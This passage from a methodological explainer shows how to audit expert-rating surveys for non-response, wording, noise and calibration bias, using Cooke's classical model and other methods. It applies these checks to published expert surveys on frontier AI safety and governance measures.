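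| Research area | Number of ratings | Importance | k | Adjusted importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 3 | 5.00 | 0.43 | 4.33 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.69 | 4.41 |

In the adjusted ranking, monitoring AI agents overtakes forecasting because it has nine ratings, which are better evidence than forecasting's three. This order depends on the assumption that individual ratings have a variance of 1, which three ratings are too few to test. If the variance were 0.5, forecasting would stay ahead.

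Shrinking also assumes that, before seeing the ratings, the organiser had no reason to expect one option to be better than another. If one policy has already succeeded in several trials, moving its rating towards the average for untested ideas would be a mistake. One reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the method, objected that the right starting point is often unclear. Shrinking cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares either, because the average contains the same bias.

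An organiser who doubts these assumptions can ask a new group of experts to rate the leading options. The new ratings played no part in choosing the winner, so their random errors are as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

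## How can a set of ratings be audited for bias?

A second panel is a good check on ratings, but an auditor can also learn a lot from the original one. The auditor can measure how much a result depends on who replied, how the organiser worded the questions and which individuals sat on the panel, and can test the experts on questions with known answers. The uncertainty is often much larger than it appears from the published percentages. If a quarter of the invited experts reply and 70% of them support a measure, support among everyone invited could be from about 18% to 92%.

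The table lists the tests in the order an auditor would normally run them. The organiser has to build the wording tests, repeat ratings and seed questions into the survey from the start. The other tests work on any finished study that publishes enough data.

| Test | Data needed | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare invited and responding experts | Size of each group, before and after | Differences of opinion within a group |
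| Reweight groups or drop one at a time | Ratings and group of each respondent | Unusual views among those in a group who replied |
| Worst-case bounds | Numbers invited, replying and agreeing | The views of experts nobody invited |
| Split ballots and reversed statements | Versions assigned at random | Errors that every version causes |
| Decoy option | Ratings of an option known to be useless | Bias that favours only serious options |
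| Coherence checks | Logically linked answers from each expert | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Noise audit | Individual ratings, some given twice | A bias the whole panel shares |
| Rank resampling | Individual ratings | A bias the whole panel shares |
| Seed questions | Estimates of quantities with known values | Whether skill carries over to the policy |

### Who replied?

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts to rate safety measures, and 76 replied. They reported the professional fields of both groups, which allows a first comparison between those invited and those who replied. The last column of the table adds invented levels of support for one measure.

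| Field | Share of those invited | Share of respondents | Weight | Invented support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 37.6% | 40.8% | 0.92 | 24 of 31 |
| Non-profits | 34.0% | 39.5% | 0.86 | 25 of 30 |
| Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% | 2.18 | 2 of 6 |
| Other | 11.2% | 11.8% | 0.95 | 6 of 9 |

The percentages imply that about 12% of the industry experts, 27% of the academics and 29% of the people at non-profits replied. To correct for these uneven response rates, the auditor weights each respondent by their group's share of those invited divided by its share of respondents. In the example, 57 of the 76 respondents (75%) support the measure, and reweighting lowers support to 71%.

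Dropping one group of raters at a time shows how much each group affects the result. In the example, support is 79% without industry and 70% without the non-profits. If dropping a group changes which of two options ranks higher, the ranking depends on how many people from that group happened to reply.

Reweighting assumes that the people who replied from a group think like those who didn't. Six industry experts stand in for about 46 colleagues. If they replied because they worry about AI more than their colleagues do, reweighting will amplify an unusual view. Reweighting also makes the result less stable, because one industry expert's change of mind would move support by 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.3. An auditor also can't correct for everything at once. Senior experts and Americans were also less likely to reply, but adjusting for field, seniority and country together would divide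 76 people among 48 combinations, many of them empty.

### How wrong could non-response make the result?

An auditor can avoid any assumption about the missing experts by calculating the two extreme cases. If r is the share of invited experts who replied and a is the share of respondents who agreed, then

lowest possible support = r × a

highest possible support = r × a + (1 − r)

An auditor can find the limits of support among everyone invited to a survey by assuming first that everyone who didn't reply disagrees, and then that they all agree. Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, received replies from 51 of the 92 experts they invited. The most popular statements had the agreement of 98% of respondents, or 50 people, so support among all 92 lies between 50/92 (54%) and 91/92 (99%). If 70% of the 76 respondents to the survey by Uuk and colleagues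 agree with a statement, the limits for all 303 experts are 17.6% and 92.5%.

These are logical limits, not estimates, and nobody has reason to think that all 227 missing experts disagree. Only the survey with the higher response rate establishes majority support among those invited without any assumption about the missing experts. The gap between the limits always equals the share who didn't reply, so it is 45 percentage points in that survey and 75 in the other.

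A reader who finds the extremes implausible can choose a narrower assumption and defend it. For example, if support among the missing experts is within 20 points of support among the respondents, the range for the second survey shrinks to 55–85%. An organiser can do better by pressing a random sample of the missing experts to answer one or two questions, which gives direct evidence of how they differ from the respondents.

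The limits do not account for experts who were never invited. Uuk and colleagues found some candidates through their own professional networks, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. An auditor can check for this by drawing up an independent list, for example from conference programmes, and counting how many of its names the organiser missed.

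### Did the wording produce the answers?

A split-ballot experiment is the most direct test of wording. Schuett and colleagues could have used one for their statement that AI companies should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an interface the company controls. Nearly all their other statements said simply that companies "should" do something, and they suspected that firmer wording would have lowered agreement with this one. Every respondent saw the same version, so the size of any effect is unknown.

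The difficulty is that expert panels are small. When the auditor compares agreement between two groups of n₁ and n₂ experts, the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the overall share who agree. With 76 experts split into two equal groups and 70% agreement, the standard error is about 10.5 percentage points. Only a difference of more than about 21 points would stand out from chance. An organiser with a long list can get more out of the same panel by randomising the wording separately for each option. Every expert then sees some options in each wording, and the auditor can estimate the average effect across the whole list. This average can hide opposite effects on different options.

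Reversed statements measure acquiescence. Half the panel sees "Licensing would be feasible" and the other half sees "Licensing would be infeasible". Let A and B be the shares who agree with each. If everyone either agrees or disagrees, and a share q of the panel agrees with whatever it reads, then

q = A + B − 1

If 85% agree with the first statement and 35% agree with the second, q is 20%. Among the other experts, 81% think licensing is feasible, since (0.85 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.81. The calculation fails if many people misread the negative statement or choose a neutral answer, so it gives a rough estimate of the problem's size rather than an exact correction.

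Adding a decoy, an option that sounds responsible but would achieve almost nothing, can test whether experts approve of anything that sounds responsible. In a survey on air pollution, the organiser might add "an annual prize for the best-written factory pollution policy". People outside the panel should confirm beforehand that the decoy would achieve almost nothing. If 70% of the experts then call it effective, 80% support for a real option is much weaker evidence that the option works. If only 10% do, a general tendency to approve is probably not the main reason for high ratings of other options. The organiser should not subtract the decoy's score from the others, because experts who spot a weak option may still overrate serious ones. The organiser should tell the experts about the decoy afterwards and keep it out of any published list of recommendations.

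Coherence checks need no second version of the questionnaire. Other things being equal, a stricter limit on a chemical should prevent at least as many illnesses as a looser one, and a policy can't be more likely to succeed by 2030 than by 2035 if success means reaching a target by that date. An expert's separate chances for adoption, enforcement and harm reduction should multiply to the chance the expert gives for all three. If the product is 0.21 but the expert puts the overall chance at 0.4, the answers conflict, and the organiser can ask the expert which one to change. When most of the panel errs in the same direction, the overall question is probably biased, though the separate answers might be wrong too.

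### Would the experts give the same scores again?

In a noise audit, experts rate the same options independently, and rate at least some of them again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers. The auditor then separates the sources of variation. The table shows invented results for ten experts who each rate every option from 1 to 5.

| Source of variation | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
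| Options | 0.30 | The panel rates some options higher than others |
| Severity | 0.20 | Some experts give lower scores to everything |
| Individual views | 0.25 | Experts differ about particular options, and do so both times |
| Occasion | 0.25 | The same expert gives a different score the second time |

The variance due to occasion is half the average squared difference between an expert's first and second ratings of an option. The intraclass correlation summarises the whole table. It is the share of the variation that comes from the options:

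intraclass correlation = variance between options / (variance between options + other variance / k)

where k is the number of experts whose scores the organiser averages. One expert's scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.30, but the average of ten has 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/10) = 0.81. If the organiser cares only about the ranking and all ten experts rate every option, severity makes no difference. Leaving it out raises the figure to 0.86.

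The intraclass correlation can be low even when experts are careful, if the options are nearly equal in quality. If the variance in quality were 0.03 instead of 0.30, the correlation for the ranking would fall to 0.38, though each expert was as consistent as before. Repeat ratings can overstate consistency if experts remember their first answers. When experts rate desirability, stable differences between them may reflect values, so only the variation between occasions is clearly noise.

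Experts can agree closely because they share the same error. In a study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions whose true answers the researchers knew. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, calculated where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts' averages explained less than 2%. On one question, the true answer was on average close to the experts' 95th percentile, so nearly all of them had guessed too low. The experts may still have differed in accuracy, because someone who misses badly in both directions can have an unremarkable average.

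When experts rate different options, severity can distort the ranking. Suppose Anna gives policy A a 4 and Ben gives policy B a 3. Both also rate policy C, to which Anna gives a 4 and Ben a 2. Ben therefore seems to be two points harsher, and after a correction for this, B beats A by one point. A model of rater severity does the same for a whole panel:

rating = overall average + quality of the option + leniency of the expert + error

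Fitting the model requires enough options that several experts have rated, and it assumes that a harsh expert is equally harsh about everything. If two groups of experts rated no options in common, the model can't distinguish a harsher group from one that rated worse options.

### How stable is the ranking?

To see how much a ranking depends on the individuals who took part, an auditor can resample the panel. The procedure, called the bootstrap, goes as follows:

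1. Draw a new panel of the same size at random from the original experts, returning each expert to the pool after each draw. Some experts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every option's score and rank, using all the ratings of the experts drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of each option's ranks.

Suppose six of ten experts rate policy A one point above policy B, and the other four rate B one point above A. The published ranking puts A first. In resampled panels, A comes first 63% of the time, B comes first 17% of the time, and they tie in the rest. Reporting A's rank as "1 or 2" would describe the evidence better than reporting it as 1.

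If the organiser recruited fixed numbers of experts from several groups, each resampled panel should keep those numbers. The method fails when very few experts have rated an option. The top-ranked area in the survey of AI research by O'Brien and colleagues had only three ratings of importance, all of them 5. Every resampled set of those ratings also averages 5, so the bootstrap would show no uncertainty, even though three ratings are too few to be sure of the average. Resampling also doesn't correct the inflation in the top-ranked option's score, because every draw comes from the same ratings, including those that were high by chance.

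### Cooke's classical model

The tests so far measure consistency and sensitivity. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs seed questions, whose true answers can be checked. The best-developed method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which is used in the TU Delft database. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for each question. These values create four intervals, which across all the questions should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

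Let N be the number of seed questions, pₖ the expected share of answers in interval k, and sₖ the observed share. The mismatch is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty interval adds zero. The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as T.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that range in interval k, then

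I = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

On a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, while one who answers 10, 30 and 70 scores 0.29. Each expert's weight is proportional to

w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst usually sets the cut-off α at the value that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. In the example below, three experts answer ten seed questions. The information scores are invented, and α is 0.05.

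| Expert | True answers in each interval | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | – | – | – | – |
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 23% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but gets no weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside them. With equal weighting, C would have had a third of the total weight.

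The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging the low and high values instead can produce a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

### Does weighting by performance work?

By 2008 the database held 45 panels that had answered seed questions. In 27 of them, according to Cooke and Goossens, the performance-weighted combination scored better than both the equally weighted one and the best single expert. In another 15 panels, it gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weighting scored best in only one panel.

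These comparisons used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the results may therefore not apply to other questions, and that performance weighting was designed to raise the same score used to pick the winner. Robert Clemen had made a similar point in 2008 and proposed a fairer test, which leaves out one seed question, sets the weights on the rest, and uses them to predict the missing one. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) recounts that Clemen found performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

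Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who gave the missing result the lower chance. The objection is fair, but weights that change so much when one question is left out are also a reason for caution.

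Later tests held back more questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 newer studies and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. An update, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), found that they did better in 42 of 49. The advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), though both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average.

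Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real differences were also due to luck, the average calibration score of a real panel should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

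An organiser who only wants a good single estimate can get most of the benefit without seed questions by asking experts for ranges and averaging their whole distributions with equal weights. In the same data, this gave errors about 1.13 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted method, while averaging only the experts' middle estimates gave errors typically 1.65 times as large. Asking for ranges therefore helped more than testing the experts did. Seed questions are more valuable when a decision depends on how wide the range is.

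Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and co-workers, though the data are public. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke, 2025) replaced the calibration score with other measures. Performance weights did better on calibration under four of the five measures compared. The fifth measure also missed some important biases in simulated experts.

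### Too few questions, or too similar

Many studies use about ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that ten are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated. According to Bolger and Rowe, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Nane and Cooke accept that the calibration score is only approximate with so few questions, but reply that it can still detect the large differences that usually exist between experts.

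Similar questions make the problem worse. If ten seed questions concern food prices in the same year, one unexpected drought can push all ten answers above an expert's ranges, so the expert looks wrong ten times because of one event. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should have failed. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

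A simple correction multiplies T by the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. An expert with five true answers in each of the four intervals has a calibration score of about 0.0001 if the 20 questions are independent, but about 0.007 if they are equivalent to only 12 independent questions. This expert still fails, but one nearer the cut-off could regain a large weight. The correction depends on how strongly the auditor thinks the questions are related, which may not be clear from the data.

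Auditors should also drop each seed question one at a time and recalculate the combined forecast. Cooke and Goossens did this for a Dutch study of office rents with five experts, in which one portfolio manager had received all the weight. For eight of the 16 seed questions, removing that question alone changed the forecast about as much as the experts differed from one another. The researchers also obtained the actual rents a year later, which allowed a rare direct check. The performance-weighted forecast was better calibrated, but the middle estimates from equal weighting were slightly closer to the actual rents.

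### Can seed questions stand in for untried policies?

A good seed question draws on the same knowledge as the real one. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices, then asked them how prices would change under different Brexit scenarios. Knowledge of supply chains and exchange rates helps with both. But the past changes happened under the old trading rules, so an expert could answer the seed questions well and still misjudge the effect of new border checks.

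Test questions can be close in subject to the ratings and still fail to measure the experts' skill. For a study of space debris, researchers asked experts how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judged the choice of questions a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. The experts' low scores did not show how well they could forecast future debris.

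The method has been used on some public programmes. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists eight studies on the effectiveness of grants, six of them on enrolling children in health insurance. One of these, a Nebraska study with just four experts, was the only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies in which equal weights beat performance weights even on the questions used to set the performance weights. Programmes like these resemble earlier ones much more than the first licensing scheme for a new technology would.

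For such a scheme, an organiser can write seed questions about its parts, such as the cost of existing inspectorates, compliance with earlier licensing rules, or the number of incident reports a regulator will publish next month. The organiser can also partly test whether skill on these questions carries over to the new policy. If weighting experts by their answers about cost improves the panel's answers about compliance, skill carries over at least between those topics. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the weights for the new policy, which differs even more from the questions used to set them.

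Seed questions also take work, and most of the early studies in the database needed one to three person-months. Cooke and colleagues advise against estimating uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is how many policy surveys work.

### What a study has to publish

Outsiders can run most of the audit if the organisers release:

- the number of experts invited and replying in each group, and how the organisers found them;
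- the full questionnaire, with definitions, versions and question order, and any options dropped before the survey;
- each respondent's ratings under a random code, including blanks and "don't know" answers;
- the formula and computer code that turned ratings into results;
- the seed questions, their true answers and each expert's estimates.

Small omissions can matter. Uuk and colleagues began with 37 measures and cut them to 27 after a workshop, so a reader needs the longer list to audit the choice of options. Leaving out "don't know" answers can also change a percentage a lot. If 53 of 76 experts agree and ten don't know, support is 70% among the whole panel but 80% among those with an opinion.

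The hardest information to provide for an audit is which group gave which ratings. Reweighting requires it, but publishing it can identify people, especially in a small field. Schuett and colleagues published their ratings and code but withheld respondents' sector and gender. They had good reason to be careful, because 33 of the 51 respondents had agreed to appear on a public list of participants. Outsiders can still resample the panel and recalculate the ranks. They can also use the sector averages in the paper to roughly reweight the mean scores, but they cannot reweight the percentages who agreed.

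Cooke and Goossens want experts' names and answers open to peer review, but their published studies name the experts without linking them to their answers. Even group results can reveal individual answers. If all six industry experts oppose a measure, a table showing 0% support reveals how each of them voted. Comparing results for two groups that differ by one person can also reveal that person's answer.

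Organisers can merge small groups before publishing to make individual experts harder to identify, but merging industry with government may hide the difference an auditor is looking for. A better solution is for an independent analyst to hold the full data, run outsiders' code on it and release only results that identify nobody. If that isn't possible, the organisers can publish their own results for every option after reweighting the groups and after leaving out each group in turn. They should choose an approach before sending the invitations, so that experts know what others will be able to learn about their answers.

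## Why do experts support almost every frontier AI safety measure they are shown?

Several teams have surveyed experts on safety measures for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the best-known result is broad support. In the first such survey, in 2023, most of the panel agreed with 49 of 50 proposed practices, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Many of the practices may well be good ideas, but the statements were general and did not mention costs, and most of the panel already worked on AI safety and governance. In later surveys, experts showed clearer priorities when they had to choose between measures, and disagreed more when a statement ruled out the alternatives.

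### Fifty things AI companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports the 2023 survey. It covered companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. These companies had few agreed safety practices at the time, and Jonas Schuett and colleagues wanted to find out which practices already had broad support. They used a purposive sample, choosing people for their knowledge rather than at random, and also considered each person's availability and willingness to take part. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies.

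On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Seven statements tied for the highest agreement, at 50 of the 51 respondents, so the percentages can't show which of the seven matters most.

Acquiescence may explain part of this high agreement, and haste may have added to it. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is at most 22 seconds for each of the 30 compulsory statements, or 13 seconds each for someone who answered all 50.

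The wording also made agreement easy. One statement called for "appropriate" safety restrictions, another for "adequate" measures against espionage, and another for a pause in development if a company detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Experts can agree with such statements while imagining very different policies, and even someone who thinks current restrictions are excessive can support "appropriate" ones.

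Support was usually lower for more specific actions. The table shows six statements about releasing powerful models.

| What AI companies should do | Strongly agree | Agree, strongly or somewhat | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set appropriate safety restrictions | 82% | 98% | 0% |
| Release models in stages, starting with few users | 49% | 92% | 4% |
| Not open-source a model unless they can show it is safe enough | 57% | 84% | 14% |
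| Strongly consider giving access only through an interface they control | 45% | 76% | 8% |
| Not release models much more capable than existing ones | 22% | 57% | 16% |
| Notify other AI companies before release | 11% | 42% | 13% |

Almost everyone supported "appropriate safety restrictions", but some of the release strategies got less support, perhaps because a specific action gives people something to object to. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements about these strategies were too general, since the right strategy depends on the situation, but "appropriate safety restrictions" is even more general. The actions also differ in other ways, so the table isn't enough to confirm either explanation.

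### Did AI company staff agree more?

The survey's most surprising finding was that AI company staff, whom the practices would restrict, agreed with them more than other experts did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the paper reports average scores of 1.54 for company staff, 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. It also reports that company staff differed significantly from both other groups (p < 0.001), but there are good reasons to doubt this.

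Schuett and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs each value in one group with each value in the other. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, with ties counting as half, so it can't exceed the total number of pairs. With one average score per person, 25 company staff and 13 academics would form 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The test must have treated every rating as a separate observation.

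The U statistic for company staff and civil society is 1,106,715, which is too large even if every rating is counted separately. U can't exceed the number of pairs between the two groups. If everyone had rated all 50 statements, the 25 company staff would have given 1,250 ratings and the 13 people in civil society 650, which makes 812,500 pairs.

Pooling ratings overstates significance because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, a problem that Carpenter and colleagues had also found in research on medical panels. The variance of a group's average is larger than the pooled test assumes by a factor of

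D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. The survey had about 45 ratings per person. If ρ is 0.2, D is 9.8, so the true standard error is about 3.1 times as large as the test assumes. A result that just reached p = 0.001 would then have a p-value of about 0.29, well within what chance could produce. The 0.2 is an assumption, but anyone could estimate the real correlation from the published ratings.

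It is even uncertain whether company staff or academics agreed more with the statements. Averaging the paper's group averages over the 50 statements gives 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so academics agreed slightly more than company staff. These figures cover only 11 of the 13 academics, but the other two would have had to disagree with the statements on balance to bring the academics' average down to 1.16.

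The overall averages also don't show how groups differed on particular statements. Company staff gave less support than academics and civil society to pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 versus 1.91) and to notifying a government before release (0.55 versus 1.23). They gave more support to letting researchers from rival companies examine models (1.22 versus 0.25). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that real differences could easily go undetected.

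### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the abstract statements had probably raised agreement, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that a survey can first establish which practices have broad support, and others can then work out the details. This is a fair defence if readers treat the survey as a list of topics to work on. It is a weaker defence of their suggestion that American regulators use the findings to prioritise policies, because respondents never had to say what they would do first or what they would give up.

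In 2025, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025) reports that both evaluators rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator was concerned that safety-minded people were over-represented and asked whether respondents would still support outside testing and audits if these significantly delayed product releases.

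The second evaluator, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, pointed out that some survey statements described what AI companies already did or planned to do. Company staff who agreed with these statements were partly endorsing their own employers' practices. The evaluators also questioned how the results could show that companies needed to improve their risk management. The survey asked only what companies should do, so that conclusion depends on Schuett and colleagues' separate reading of what companies had said publicly.

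### Measures that always work as planned

In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would "effectively reduce" four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. For outside audits before release, it was 62% to 87%.

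Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore cover only whether a measure reduces harm once a government has adopted and enforced it. These assumptions help some measures more than others. An outside audit depends heavily on the auditor's skill and independence, and several respondents noted that auditors had no standard methods for many of the risks. Assuming good execution removes most of these problems, but it makes less difference to a simple rule such as registering large training runs with a government.

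Some respondents objected that the measures' effectiveness depended on conditions that might not hold. Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effects, and warn that agreement is not endorsement because they did not ask respondents to weigh costs. They still recommend eight of the measures as policy priorities.

The paper also reports that at least 91% of experts thought each measure technically feasible, but the survey had no separate question about feasibility. "Not feasible" was one of the possible answers to the question about effectiveness, and the 91% includes everyone who chose any other answer, even "I don't know". Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and their views were more mixed. Several doubted that researchers could yet reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

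### How an AI safety conference shaped the list

Uuk and colleagues had 15 people rate a list of 37 measures for a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which researches AI safety. They then cut the list to 27. The five highest-rated measures all stayed. Of the five lowest-rated, they dropped three: labels for AI-generated content, restrictions on deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), and limits on access for users who had misused a model. They merged the other two, ethics reviews and a rule that two people must approve critical decisions, into a broader measure on company governance.

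Removing unpopular measures tends to raise the average support across those that remain. Because of the removals, the main panel also never rated the two measures aimed most directly at political disinformation. Experts on democracy, who made up 17% of that panel, might have disagreed with the people at the conference about those two measures.

The conference survey asked how effective each measure would be, and no measure got the top grade, "extremely effective", from a majority, although participants were also told to imagine a well-executed version. The two surveys had different participants and lists of measures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording. But the result is consistent with the idea that people may agree a measure would "effectively reduce" a risk without expecting a large reduction.

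The 2024 survey was not independent of the 2023 survey. Uuk and colleagues cite the earlier paper as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, and Schuett reviewed their draft. At least three people took part in both surveys. Similar results are therefore less reassuring than they would be if two teams had separately drawn up their lists and chosen their panels.

### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Respondents to the 2024 survey also chose the ten measures that they thought would together reduce risk most. They had to leave out the other 17, however many they had rated as effective. If everyone chooses ten of the 27, the average measure is chosen by 37% of respondents. Nearly two-thirds chose audits by outsiders before release, which is a clear preference. More than 40% chose each of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, but 40% is only slightly above average.

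Experts favoured similar measures when they rated each one separately and when they chose their top ten, but the order differed. Two measures that would give outside researchers access to models did better in the separate ratings, possibly because they overlap, so an expert who chose one had less reason to choose the other. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI did better in the top-ten choices. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts might consider the ban more effective in combination with other measures, but accept that such differences could also come from inconsistent answers to a long survey.

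The way the list was divided also matters. The measure on company governance combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audits and approval by several people, so an expert could select all five with a single choice. The top-rated measure, on incident reports and security information, also combined two measures that were separate on the longer list.

Asking experts to choose ten measures shows priorities that separate ratings don't, but it treats every measure as equally expensive. An organiser could instead estimate each measure's cost and ask experts to spend a fixed budget. An expert might then prefer three cheap measures to one costly audit scheme, even if the scheme was the most effective single measure.

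### What the experts rejected

Experts decisively reject some statements about AI safety. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and other organisations. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which an AI system needs extra safety measures. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts rated at least some of 98 statements about thresholds.

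| Statement | Average, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
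| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The five statements with the lowest averages all proposed a single threshold or put one kind of organisation in sole charge. Acquiescence can't be the only reason for the high agreement in AI safety surveys, or experts would have agreed with these statements too. But words such as "alone" and "single" make a statement easy to reject, just as "appropriate" makes one easy to accept, so we learn little from either kind of statement about what experts think of the options in between.

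The experts were most divided over whether to base some thresholds on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Supporters said compute is easy to measure, while critics said it is a poor guide to risk and that companies can get around such thresholds. The experts also disagreed about whether companies should pause development when a model crosses a capability threshold, and whether models that anyone can download should have separate thresholds. These questions are harder than whether thresholds should be enforceable, because every answer clearly disadvantages someone.

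Private-sector experts were slightly against using compute to decide which systems need closer examination (−0.17), while other experts were in favour (0.79). This comparison may rest on only 12 private-sector experts and 33 others, since those group sizes are consistent with all the averages published for the sector comparisons. With 98 statements to compare, some differences between the groups would also arise by chance.

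Schuett, Choi and colleagues never directly asked the experts whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their survey may have implied it. Some participants questioned this in their comments. The experts' answers are therefore better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them.

### Do people who know more about AI safety worry more?

The 2023 survey's organisers chose people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance. If people who know this field well tend to be more worried about AI, choosing experts for their knowledge would produce a worried panel, even if the organisers never considered anyone's opinions.

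*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the participants least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Participants rated their familiarity with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

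On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in another sample.

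Field's results also show that agreement with a general statement can mean little. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

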